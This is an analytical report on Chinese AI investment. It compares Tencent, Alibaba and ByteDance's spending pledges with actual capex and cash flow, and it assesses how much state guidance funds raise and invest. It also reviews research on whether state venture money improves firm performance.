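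| Tencent, May 2020 | 500 billion yuan over five years | 79.2 billion of capex in 2025; 100 billion a year needed | Almost certainly well below 100 percent on capex alone |
| Alibaba, February 2025 | At least 380 billion yuan over three years | About 244 billion of capex by September 2026 | 64 percent, with 53 percent of the time gone |
| Tencent, for 2026 | More than 36 billion yuan on AI | 166 billion of total capex in nine months | Very probably above 100 percent |
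| ByteDance, for 2026 | 160 billion yuan, later 400 to 500 billion | No published accounts | Unknown |

The two recent pledges that outsiders can test have done much better than the two from 2020. This does not show that Chinese companies have become more honest, because the newer pledges were narrower and closer to what the companies were already spending, and Alibaba at least had customers waiting. A future pledge as vague as Tencent's in 2020, and as closely tied to a government campaign, might do no better.

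Even what the Chinese companies have actually spent is small by American standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of as much as $725 billion in 2026, an average of about $181 billion each. If Tencent and Alibaba keep spending at their recent pace for the rest of the year, Tencent would spend about $37 billion in 2026 and Alibaba about $30 billion. Baidu would add about $6 billion, and ByteDance would add $70 billion if it spent everything it has discussed. The total of roughly $143 billion is a fifth of the American figure and less than the average for one of the four American companies. If ByteDance instead spent its May figure of about $30 billion, the share would drop to a seventh.

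Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research in Singapore, argues that the gap is narrower than it looks because building data centres costs less in China. His argument is fair for the buildings but less convincing for the equipment inside them, since more expensive components account for part of the higher spending at both Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Alibaba's results and reports about ByteDance. It also isn't clear that matching the Americans would be wise. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, warned of over-investment by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in March 2025, a month after his own company's pledge.

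### Where the cash comes from

Alibaba now spends more cash than it generates. Its free cash flow fell from 156.2 billion yuan in the year to March 2024 to 73.9 billion the following year. It was negative 46.6 billion in the year to March 2026 and negative 79.1 billion in the next six months.

AI isn't the only cause. For the year to March 2026, Alibaba blamed quick commerce (fast delivery of meals and goods) as well as cloud infrastructure. Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan had been using subsidies to compete for these customers. Catherine Lim and Jason Zhu, analysts quoted by Mint in August, expected Alibaba's operating cash flow to improve as competition eased, though record capital spending might absorb much of the gain. The delivery losses have narrowed since then, and the cash outflow was smaller in the September quarter than in the June quarter.

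At the end of September Alibaba held 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, so this money has to last seven more quarters. Ignoring its debts and any new borrowing, Alibaba could cover an average outflow of about 70 billion yuan a quarter. The average over the last two quarters was about 40 billion. Alibaba can therefore afford a considerably larger outflow in 2027 than in 2026, but not one that doubles and stays at that level. It could also cut payments to shareholders first, which included a dividend of about $2.5 billion for the last financial year.

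Alibaba's $10 billion share sale in August raised only about as much as the company spent on capex in the June quarter. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba's shares have fallen about 40 percent this year. Raising the same amount again would therefore dilute existing shareholders more than it would have in January.

Tencent went from 102.4 billion yuan of net cash in September 2025 to 13.7 billion of net debt a year later. Its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was negative 69.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Tencent says it would have been positive 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power, so those payments came to 86 billion. They were counted in operating cash flow, so they appear to have come on top of the 81.4 billion of capex, and capex alone understates how much Tencent is now paying for compute.

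Whether this is a problem depends on how often Tencent has to pay in advance. Without the prepayments, its ordinary business covered a record quarter of capex with money left over. If the payments secured several years of supply, Tencent could keep capex at this level through 2027 without borrowing much more. If it has to make similar payments every few quarters, they are a regular cost of AI, and Tencent is spending far more than it earns. Even then, it could sell some of its stakes in other listed companies, which were worth 800.8 billion yuan in September 2025.

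Alibaba's cash flow is distorted in the opposite direction, because customers' advance payments for cloud services raised it in the September quarter. The reported figures therefore make Alibaba's underlying position look somewhat better than it is, and Tencent's somewhat worse.

ByteDance has the most ambitious plan, and its profits are already falling. Its net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, although revenue rose about 30 percent, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its net margin fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2024 and about 16.7 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

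At its first-half rate, ByteDance would make about $40 billion in profit over the full year, against possible capex of $70 billion. The difference is almost exactly the size of the loan it took in September, reportedly the largest in its history. The comparison is crude because profit is calculated after depreciation, so the company takes in more cash than its profit suggests. But by the same calculation, the gap would grow to $60 billion in 2027 if capex reached $100 billion and profit did not grow. ByteDance would probably need more loans or new shareholders. It could attract new shareholders, since investors recently valued it at $550 billion, but it has shown little hurry to list its shares. Of the three companies, it depends most on lenders being as willing to lend in 2027 as they were in 2026.

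### What AI earns so far

The companies can keep spending after their savings run out only if AI begins to pay for it. Alibaba, which gives the clearest figures, had revenue from AI-related products of 9.0 billion yuan in the March quarter of 2026, 12.4 billion in the June quarter and 17.9 billion in the September quarter, so it nearly doubled in six months. The company expects these products to bring in more than half of its cloud revenue from outside customers within a year, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. Their share was 30 percent in the March quarter.

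Wu has said that AI computing equipment can pay for itself within three years. To recover the 126 billion yuan it spent on capex in the year to March 2026 that quickly, Alibaba would need about 42 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. That is nearly 60 percent of the revenue from AI products, which is now running at about 72 billion a year. The target is demanding but conceivable, given how fast that revenue is growing. Recovering the cost of the next batch of equipment in three years would be much harder, since Alibaba spent almost as much in the following six months as in that whole year.

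Some of this revenue may also be less secure than it looks. Alibaba says the growth comes partly from AI laboratories that rent its computers to train and run their models, alongside carmakers, banks and other businesses. If developers that depend on investors' money, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, can no longer raise it, the cloud providers will lose customers when their own expansion is most expensive. Wu already expects slower growth for other reasons, citing the American rules and uncertain supplies. His target for cloud revenue growth next year is 30 to 45 percent, compared with 53 percent in the September quarter.

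Renting out computing power is profitable for Alibaba. Its cloud division, which includes older services as well as AI, made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter. The division that builds the Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, compared with a loss of 13.9 billion the quarter before. Together, the two divisions lost less than 2 billion yuan in the September quarter, but adjusted profit spreads the cost of new equipment over the years it is used.

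Low prices are the main reason the model business loses so much. Mint reported that Chinese companies still offer most of their models free or for much lower fees than American ones. Alibaba had made a more serious effort to charge earlier in 2026, but it went back to trying to attract users in August, when it released its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, for anyone to download. ByteDance has introduced a subscription for its Doubao chatbot, though people in China rarely pay for online services. Free users also cost an AI company more than they cost a social network, because every answer uses computing power. Alibaba said the rising cost of running the Qwen app was one reason its losses were larger than a year earlier.

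Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, shows how far usage can outpace income. More than 10 million people use it each day, consuming over 100 trillion tokens. If Tencent charged for every token at DeepSeek's 2024 launch price of 1 yuan per million, it would collect about 36 billion yuan a year, or roughly a ninth of its prospective capex for 2027. This is only an illustration, since Tencent sells other AI services and also uses AI to improve its advertising and games. Its cloud revenue rose 35 percent in the third quarter. Martin Lau expects revenue from AI products to follow usage and profit to follow revenue, but said that nobody knows when.

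### What would settle whether it lasts

A drop in capex in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that the companies had run out of money. Tencent's capex fell in the third quarter of 2025, when it had plenty of cash but too few chips. If spending falls while cash builds up, a chip shortage is the likely cause. If it falls while free cash flow is still negative and debt is rising, the companies have probably reached the limit of what they or their lenders will fund. Tencent has already announced an easing in 2028, so that would not be a sign of either problem.

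Tencent's next two sets of results should show whether the 86 billion yuan of advance payments were a one-off. If free cash flow turns positive while capex stays around 80 billion yuan a quarter, the company's guidance for 2027 is believable. Another large prepayment would suggest that Tencent is spending well above its capex on AI, and that it may have to choose between renting computing power and building it.

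For Alibaba, the most useful evidence will be the revised investment plan, if Wu publishes one. Until then, readers can compare the outflow with the 70 billion yuan a quarter that its cash would cover. Cloud growth near the bottom of the 30 to 45 percent range would make Wu's promise of positive cash flow in 2028 hard to keep without cutting capex. A smaller loss on Qwen would help, particularly if it came from paying customers rather than a tighter limit on free use.

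ByteDance will be the hardest to judge. A second loan of similar size in the first half of 2027, or preparations for a stock-market listing, would suggest that it is serious about spending $100 billion. A listing would also require it to publish accounts, so outsiders could finally compare its plans with what it spent.

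## Do state funds raise and invest what they announce?

Alibaba could start spending on its pledge at once, but a guidance fund has to raise its money first. It can raise less than it announced and then invest less than it raised. The available statistics cover fundraising much better than investment.

### The national totals

Luong and colleagues report that Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research firm, counted 1,741 guidance funds in the first quarter of 2020. These funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their registered targets of 11 trillion yuan. By 2022 there were 2,107 funds, which had raised 6.51 trillion yuan, or 51 percent of their targets of 12.84 trillion yuan.

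Between those two counts, targets rose by 1.84 trillion yuan and money raised by 1.75 trillion, or 95 percent as much. New funds may have raised a smaller share of their targets than that, because some of the new money went to old funds that were still collecting, and when a government closes a dormant fund, its unmet target can drop out of the total. Shenzhen, for example, closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. The counts are also not fully consistent with each other. Zero2IPO's data for the end of 2021 show 1,849 funds with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan, which is less than the total for early 2020. The share of targets raised probably did improve, but perhaps by less than the rise from 43 to 51 percent suggests.

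The typical fund does worse than the average. At the end of 2021, only 480 funds, or 26 percent, had reached their targets, and more than 61 percent were still raising money. National funds pull the average up because, though few, they are typically several times larger than local ones. The first phase of the Big Fund raised 139 billion yuan against a planned 120 billion.

Outside investors have contributed much less than the sponsors hoped. Luong and colleagues quote a 2016 report by China's National Audit Office on 235 funds in 16 provinces, which found that "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital," meaning money from outside investors. The English is ambiguous because "funds" could mean the investment vehicles or the money. It more likely means that outside investors had supplied 15 percent of the money received, while sponsors usually plan for 70 to 80 percent.

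National totals count what investors have promised, so even money described as "raised" may not have been paid yet. For example, the model developer Zhipu, the venture firm Jiangmen Ventures and several partners set up a small AI fund, registered in Hangzhou in September 2026, with 1 billion yuan of subscribed capital, according to QuantGroup (2026), whose affiliate is one of the partners. Two investors backed by the local government hold 60 percent. The partners have until September 2031 to pay. Investors in venture funds commonly pay in stages as the manager finds deals, but a national count could record 1 billion yuan as raised in 2026 even if most of the cash arrived five years later.

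### From money raised to money invested

In 2018 the National Audit Office checked 36 provincial venture guidance funds and found that six had never made an investment. Zero2IPO's database suggests a much higher share. At the end of 2021 it listed at least one investment, in a company or a sub-fund, for only 633 of the 1,849 funds, so about two-thirds had apparently made none.

The true share of dormant funds probably lies between the auditors' one in six and the database's two in three. The auditors looked at a small sample of provincial funds, which are probably better run than city and district funds, so their figure may be too low. The database may overstate the share because it includes funds that had only just opened and relies on public records, which miss undisclosed deals.

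Neither figure measures the share of announced money that managers have invested. Multiplying the 51 percent raised by the 34 percent of funds that were active would not give that share either, because the active funds are probably larger than the others and a fund that has made one small investment counts the same as one that has invested all its money. Nobody outside the government has a reliable national figure for the share invested.

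It is harder to tell how much a state fund has invested in companies when it invests through other funds. The parent fund can count its contribution as invested as soon as it pays a sub-fund, though the money may still have to pass through another fund before it reaches a company. In 2015 the central government created a venture guidance fund for emerging industries with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds raised about 18 billion yuan when it opened in 2017 and put 4.5 billion into sub-funds of its own. The money did eventually move, and the sub-fund's manager has made more than 200 investments in companies and funds.

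Funds can also spend money on things they were not set up to support, so a high realisation rate for money invested could overstate how much reached the intended projects. Luong and colleagues cite a 2016 audit in Shandong province which found that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance-fund capital had gone into uses such as loans and asset-management products. In Zhejiang, the manager of one county's fund spent about 91 million yuan on shares in companies already trading on an over-the-counter market.

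### Why the funds fall short

State funds fall short of their targets partly because some government sponsors put in little money. A private-equity executive who works with guidance funds said in 2022 that governments in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu could line up as much as 70 percent of a fund's target, while those in some northern provinces might provide 10 percent at most and leave the manager to find the rest.

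Local governments commonly require a fund to invest in their own area, and they expect it to raise two or three yuan of private money for each yuan they contribute. Leading venture firms can raise money without accepting such terms, so they have little reason to manage these funds. The managers therefore tend to be weaker firms, which need the government's contribution but have trouble raising the private share.

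Restrictions on where funds can invest also make it harder to invest the money once it is raised. A few years before 2017, local funds generally had to put 70 percent of their money into local companies. By 2017 many had lowered this to 50 percent, and some to 40. A city with few good companies still has to find local investments for a great deal of money. Almost every province set up a fund for biotechnology and drugs, although only a few cities had strong companies in the field.

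Officials also have personal reasons to announce more than they invest. Announcing a large target shows enthusiasm for Beijing's priorities and requires no spending, while a failed investment can lead to an accusation of losing state assets, which became more dangerous during Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption. An official who approves a particular deal can be blamed more easily than a state company that contributes to a fund, because the company can point to government policy. The former official who said that nobody blames state-owned investors for losses made through guidance funds was talking about those companies, so his account and this one could both be accurate. In 2019, government finance or asset-supervision departments had the final say over investments by 29 percent of the funds.

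State funds can stall after the officials who backed them leave. In 2016 the city of Guiyang, in the poor southwestern province of Guizhou, helped set up a fund for the data industry, which its founders expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader behind the plan, moved to Chongqing in July 2017. Four years later, Zero2IPO's database still listed no investments by the fund. Guizhou's wider data policy did attract Tencent, Huawei and Apple, which all stored data in the province, but these were established companies based elsewhere, and the fund was supposed to create new local ones.

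### What the funds' defenders reply

The best defence of slow spending is that technology investment takes time. The manager of a leading fund told an interviewer in 2019 that it takes at least five or six years to see whether an investment in a technology startup has worked, and that many private investors won't wait that long. If the state's role is to be more patient than private investors, a fund with unspent money in its third year may simply be investing carefully.

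A fund that invests quickly may do worse than one that leaves its money idle. Dalian's guidance fund raised 450 million yuan, and a sub-fund invested in 15 projects. Eleven of them missed expectations, and eight were in court by the time the sub-fund tried to withdraw its money, according to a 2019 audit cited by Luong and colleagues.

Some governments have also found ways to avoid leaving money idle. Weifang, a city in Shandong, looks for projects before setting up funds. It built one fund around Shengrui Transmission, a local company that had developed an eight-speed automatic gearbox but couldn't afford to mass-produce it. The fund invested 13.2 million yuan in equity and lent the company 100 million, almost nine-tenths of the total. Starting with a project makes the money much more likely to be used, but it doesn't produce headlines about tens of billions of yuan.

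Defenders of the funds can also point to rules the Ministry of Finance issued in 2020, aimed at funds that sit idle or raise less outside money than agreed. The share of funds reaching their targets fell steadily from 2012 to 2018 and then began to recover.

The funds' long time horizons explain delays better than they explain the shortfall in fundraising. In 2016, at the height of the boom, governments set up funds that aimed to raise nearly 3 trillion yuan. By the end of 2022 those funds were at least six years old, yet guidance funds as a whole had raised only about half of what they had announced. Most of the evidence is several years old and covers every industry that local governments wanted to support, not just AI. AI funds announced since ChatGPT's release might attract investors more easily.

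### Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan

Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund on 14 April 2026 as part of a plan to become a global centre for industry-specific AI models. According to Macao News, a deputy director of the city's finance bureau said at the launch that the city would provide no more than 35 percent of the money, and the city and its districts together no more than 40 percent. The first phase consists of three sub-funds of between 500 million and 3 billion yuan each.

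| Part of the fund | Billion yuan | Share of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Announced sum | 20 | 100 percent |
| Most that the city will provide | 7 | 35 percent |
| Most that the city and districts will provide | 8 | 40 percent |
| First three sub-funds | 1.5 to 9 | 7.5 to 45 percent |
| City and district money in those sub-funds, if the 40 percent cap applies to each | at most 0.6 to 3.6 | at most 3 to 18 percent |

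At least 12 billion yuan has to come from sources other than the city and district governments. If all three sub-funds are at the small end of the range, the first phase will be worth 1.5 billion yuan, perhaps 600 million of it from public budgets. The sub-funds still have to invest that money, so AI companies may receive it over several years.

Guangzhou should do better than Guiyang. It is a rich coastal city with many companies to invest in, and its state-owned enterprises could supply much of the missing 12 billion, because the caps as described apply only to governments. At the end of 2025 those enterprises already oversaw more than 500 funds. Nearly 200 of them, with a combined size of over 160 billion yuan, listed AI as a main area of investment. The new fund therefore adds about an eighth to what the city already classes as AI funds. That category is broad, and the existing funds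 have backed the chip manufacturer CanSemi, the chip designers Cambricon and Unisoc, and companies working on smart driving and robots.

The city also requires the new fund to earn at least 4 percent a year. That is modest for a successful venture fund, but any minimum makes early-stage investments harder to justify because most of them lose money. Guidance funds already lean towards safer companies. A state financial outlet reported in 2018 that about a quarter of their investments were in seed or startup companies and almost three-quarters were in expanding or mature ones. Guangzhou's money will probably do more to help existing firms sell AI to local industry than to help anyone build a frontier model, which roughly matches the city's stated aims.

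### The National AI fund and the larger national plans

The National AI fund had an easier start, since the state took part of its 60 billion yuan from the Big Fund's third phase. The doubt is how much it has invested. On 19 October 2026, about 21 months after the fund's creation, an official of the industry ministry said that it had invested in a number of high-quality projects. He gave no total, at least in the account by 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), which lists three direct investments made public so far:

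- about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek's first round
- 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of the Chinese business of Kling AI, the video-generation arm of the short-video company Kuaishou
- an undisclosed amount in Moonshot, in a round that valued the company at $35 billion

The fund's known investments so far are small stakes in developers that were already famous. The two known amounts total 2.38 billion yuan, or 4 percent of the announced sum. If the Moonshot stake cost as much as the Kling stake, the share would be a little over 6 percent. These are minimum figures, because the fund may have made undisclosed investments, including through other funds.

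The DeepSeek investment also shows that press reports of state money can be unreliable. In May the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first round, according to Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. Later that month the Indonesian article *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), citing Fortune, described the Big Fund's investment as already made. But when DeepSeek's company registration changed in July, the new state shareholder was the National AI fund, with about 0.28 percent, 东方财富网 reported. That stake matches an investment of 980 million yuan at the reported valuation of 350 billion. The earlier reports had some basis, given where the National AI fund's money came from, but it would have been wrong to record a large Big Fund investment in May.

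The national venture guidance fund has a much larger announced total of 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, and it started with 100 billion. To reach that total, outside investors would have to supply about 70 percent of the money in both the regional funds and their sub-funds. If each level raised only half as much outside money for each yuan it received, the total would be about 470 billion. At the ratio the auditors seem to have found in 2016, it would be about 140 billion.

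The last of these is a very pessimistic case, because the fund is new and has Beijing's full attention. But even if it raised and invested the full trillion yuan over 20 years, that would be 50 billion a year, shared among several technologies, which is modest next to company spending. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The largest figure is a 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan reported in June 2026. It is 33 times the size of the National AI fund, but it is a reported plan rather than a fund, so adding it to fund targets would combine two different things. Nobody can calculate a realisation rate until a government document gives the contributors and the years covered. Telecom operators and cloud companies might also have already planned some of the construction.

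### State money in the leading developers

Most of the state money known to have reached DeepSeek came from state-backed telecom and financial companies rather than AI funds. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round, which closed in autumn 2026. State-backed investors supplied 27 percent of that, up from 2 percent of the first round, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, which relays a report by The Information. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities invested 8 billion yuan each. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life also took part.

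DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amounts, as Yicai noted in November, but registration records from that month support the reported split. They list 31 new partners in the vehicle that holds the investors' shares, with 9.57 percent for Tencent and 7.65 percent each for China Mobile and CITIC Securities, 凤凰网 reported. If Tencent's share represents its reported 10 billion yuan, the other two represent about 8 billion each.

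Across both rounds, the reported percentages imply about 29.5 billion yuan of state-backed money, 30 times what the National AI fund invested. Tracking only the announced funds would miss nearly all of it. Counting the National AI fund's announced 60 billion yuan as support for developers would also be wrong, because they had received only a small fraction of that from the fund.

State-backed investors came to DeepSeek in large numbers when it was already worth hundreds of billions of yuan and had been offered twice as much money as it first sought. Guidance funds, by comparison, raise about half of what they seek. Chinese state companies evidently have plenty to invest in companies they like, which suggests that weak projects and unattractive terms limit guidance funds at least as much as a shortage of capital does.

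DeepSeek also gave its new state investors little formal power. The second round kept the first round's structure, so they received no voting rights, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). At least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules didn't allow it to invest through such a structure, 凤凰网 reported. The National AI fund has a direct stake, but the new shares issued in the second round would have diluted it from 0.28 percent to about 0.23 percent unless the fund bought more. Beijing has other ways to influence these companies. In April 2026, the authorities reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment.

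State involvement in Chinese AI deals has grown fast. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI*. But the number of deals is a poor guide to the amount invested, because a deal can be very small. The median Chinese AI deal in 2026 was worth $7.4 million, and 140 deals of that size would total about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of the state-backed money in DeepSeek's second round. That total isn't an estimate of state spending, since the average deal is surely larger than the median.

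### Why estimates of public AI spending differ so much

Estimates of what the Chinese state spends on AI vary widely because they measure different things. For example, the National AI fund can add 60 billion yuan to a total if the analyst counts announced sums, but about 2.4 billion if the analyst counts only investments of known size.

The amount of state support for DeepSeek depends on which investors are counted. Counting only the National AI fund gives about 1 billion yuan, while including every state-backed investor gives about 29.5 billion. The larger figure includes China Mobile's 8 billion yuan, which is public money in one sense because the state controls the company. But it is also a commercial investment by a company with its own revenue, and it did not come from a government budget.

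Analysts also have to decide what counts as AI. Guangzhou's 160 billion yuan of AI-focused funds includes investment in chip manufacturing, which an estimate of AI research spending would leave out. That estimate would include research grants, which wouldn't appear in any count of guidance funds. Equity investments are also hard to count as spending, because the state hopes to get the money back with a return. If a buyback clause protects the stake and the company can pay, recording the investment as spending overstates its cost to the public.

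A 20-year target may also average out to a modest annual figure, but an analyst who counts the whole amount in the year of the announcement will report a surge in state spending that never took place. Comparisons between China and another country therefore need to use the same definition for both. Chinese fund targets include hoped-for private money, so it makes little sense to compare them with an American government research budget.

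### What disclosure would settle the matter

A reader could answer most of this question with four figures for each fund: the registered target, the cash contributors have paid in, the cash that has reached operating companies, and the cash that has come back. The paid-in figure should separate government budgets, state-owned companies and private investors, since the term "social capital" covers both of the last two. The figure for cash reaching companies should exclude transfers between funds, to avoid double counting.

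The National AI fund would be the easiest place to start because it is a single fund with one announced total. The ministry could publish how much the fund has paid to companies, including the Moonshot investment and anything invested through other funds. If the known deals are most of what the fund has done, it would have to invest about 27 billion yuan more to reach half of its announced total by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 20 investments the size of the one in Kling in 14 months. If the amount paid is already above 20 billion yuan, the public list of deals is badly incomplete and the fund's announced total should be discounted much less.

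Tianjin and Shanghai announced AI funds in 2018 and 2019, long enough ago that slow investing would no longer explain much of a shortfall. An audited account of what the two funds raised, which companies they backed and how much cash they recovered would be the best evidence on local funds. It would be a better guide than any national average to what Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan will achieve.

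## What state investment has produced in AI, chips and electric vehicles

Guidance funds raise about half of what they announce, which is still a very large sum, and a good deal of it has reached companies. It is hard to establish whether those companies did better because of the money, because officials choose which firms to fund, and a promising firm might well have found the money elsewhere.

### AI firms with state investors

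*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces state money into AI firms through the holdings of 1,863 government funds from 2000 to 2023. Its data on the funds and their deals come from two commercial databases, matched with Chinese company registration records compiled by the service Tianyancha. Those records list shareholders, so they include unpublicised deals.

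Only 27 percent of the money went directly into operating companies, meaning those that produce goods or services. The rest went into other funds, many of which invested in yet more funds. The economists therefore traced each fund's holdings through as many as four layers, stopping at any operating company they reached. They linked more than 90 percent of the money to operating companies this way.

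The researchers identified AI firms by searching registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "big data" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, and 9,623 of them had received a total of $184 billion in state money. A Stanford summary of the research, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, describes the money as going to all 1.4 million, which overstates the number of recipients by a factor of almost 150.

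A company that sells factory automation counts as an AI firm in the paper, so most of the $184 billion may have little to do with AI models. The paper also gives a total of $912 billion for all industries, which it describes as money "invested" in one place and "total capital" in another. Total capital is more likely, because the figure is close to the 6.51 trillion yuan that guidance funds had raised by the end of 2022. The figure therefore does not establish that the funds had invested nearly everything they raised.

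The economists measured performance by counting the major AI software products each firm had made. The table compares firms that had state or private venture investors with AI firms that had neither.

| Difference from AI firms without venture investors | State investors | Private investors |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the first investment | 1.1 more | 3.1 more |
| Software products by 2023, allowing for age and earlier output | 6.3 more | 14.4 more |
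| Growth in output, with the same allowances | 507 percentage points higher | 380 percentage points higher |

State funds backed firms with weaker records, and those firms then grew faster in percentage terms than privately backed firms but did not catch up in total output. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to fourteen grows by only 367 percent but adds more than twice as many products. Growth rates are useful for judging whether state funds find neglected firms, but the relevant measure of where most of China's AI software comes from is total output, which is higher among privately backed firms.

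Beraja and colleagues think the growth of state-backed firms is hard to reconcile with theories that emphasise corruption and waste. Geography is part of their explanation. Private venture firms cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and restrictions on moving within China keep some founders from going there. State funds are spread more evenly, so they can find firms that private investors never see. Firms backed by a state fund from their own area had made about 9 percent more software by 2023 than firms backed by state funds from elsewhere, although the two groups started level. Among firms with private investors, the same gap was about 20 percent, so local knowledge seems to help private investors more than officials.

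About 71 percent of the AI firms with both state and private investors received state money first. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government bought its stake directly than when it invested through another fund. It was 21 percentage points more likely after a direct investment by the firm's hometown government than after an indirect investment by a government from elsewhere, and this gap was larger for firms with little software to show. The paper suggests that private investors treat officials' choice of a firm as information about future policy, which matters most when they have little other information.

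### Why the growth may not be due to the money

These results show that state-backed firms did well, but not that they would have done worse without the state. If officials are good at spotting firms that are about to grow, those firms would have grown faster than average whoever funded them. The hometown result gives some support to this explanation, since it suggests that local funds know things about firms that don't appear in the data. Controlling for firms' age and earlier output doesn't account for such unmeasured differences.

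Any investor's firms would also look productive next to this comparison group. The average firm among the 1.4 million had made fewer than one software product by 2023, and many had probably never tried to make any. About 43 percent of the state-backed firms also had private investors, so state and private investors share the credit for those firms' output.

Government contracts also make the effect of state investment harder to isolate. Chinese governments buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, according to the paper, and earlier research by three of the same authors found that government purchases of facial recognition played an important role in stimulating innovation. A city that owns part of a firm may also be its customer, and the contract may have helped the firm more than the investment did.

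The 71 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it leaves out every firm that took state money and never attracted a private investor. Also, if state funds invest earlier, most firms with both kinds of investor will have had state money first even if private investors ignore it. The difference between direct and indirect stakes is better evidence of a signal. But officials presumably choose direct stakes more carefully, and some private investors may want the political connections that come with a state shareholder, as the paper acknowledges.

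The bias could also run in the opposite direction. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) reports a field experiment on how managers of Chinese venture and private-equity funds feel about state money. The average manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid it, according to SCCEI's summary of the experiment, *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* The best-performing private firms disliked it most, mainly because they feared political interference, while state-owned firms did not mind it. If the strongest managers turn state money down, it goes to weaker ones, and a simple comparison will understate how useful the money is.

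### Studies that come closer to a cause

The estimated effect of the Innofund, a state programme of grants for small technology firms, depends on the method used. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes two sets of results. One team matched recipients with similar firms that had no grant and found that recipients had more patents, more sales of new products and more exports. Another team used the programme's internal records to compare applicants just above the cut-off for a grant with those just below it, and found that the grants had no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. The second design is more convincing because firms so close to the cut-off should be nearly identical in quality.

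No one has found such a cut-off for China's AI funds. The nearest substitute is a change in the law. In 2014 Beijing tightened local budgets and barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies lost more than others and had a stronger reason to switch to buying shares in companies. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, compared the two groups of cities before and after the reform:

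- For each percentage point of extra subsidy before the reform, a city's government venture investment rose by 0.4 percent afterwards.
- Each 1 percent increase in exposure to the reform reduced the number of new firms by 0.08 percent, but the new firms registered more capital.
- The more exposed cities gained more patents and citations, and more private venture investment.

The researchers read this as evidence that state equity works better than subsidies, which is what Luong and colleagues suspected. It is the best causal evidence available on the general policy. But the reform cut subsidies while encouraging equity, so some of the improvement may come from ending bad subsidies. Registered capital is also a doubtful sign of quality, for the same reason that a fund's registered target is. Even if state equity works better than subsidies in a city, the city might have done better with neither.

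Results for individual firms are less encouraging. *Impacts of industrial guidance funds on the performance of Chinese manufacturing enterprises*, by Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami, compared changes at manufacturers that had received guidance-fund money with changes at similar firms that hadn't. The recipients plainly spent the money on plant and people. Within two years their fixed assets had grown by about 50 percentage points more than average and their workforce by about 20. There was no clear gain in sales or in research spending relative to sales, and productivity may have fallen. The sample had at most 126 firms, and two years is too short to judge a new factory, so a later gain in sales is quite possible.

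Cash subsidies have the worst record. Branstetter and colleagues studied the subsidies that companies listed on China's stock exchanges had to disclose from 2007 to 2018, which grew from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. A firm's productivity tended to be slightly lower in years when it received larger subsidies. They estimate that doubling a firm's subsidies three years in a row would be associated with about 2 percent lower productivity. Subsidies labelled as research support had no statistically significant effect on productivity. They call the analysis largely descriptive, and a firm may receive more help because it is struggling, so the lack of any visible gain is more informative than the negative association.

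State support can help a firm but harm the economy if it moves capital and workers away from better uses. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4 percent of China's GDP a year. Its model implies that industrial policy misallocates resources and so lowers the productivity of the whole economy by about 1.2 percent. Companies have lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copy other cities' industrial policies, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu. Many of the cities that announce AI funds are copying other cities in this way.

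None of these studies covers developers of large language models. They suggest that in the broader AI sector, state equity funds will buy equipment, create jobs and probably encourage patenting. They also suggest that the funds will do less harm than cash subsidies and have little or no effect on productivity.

### Wu Dao and Zhipu

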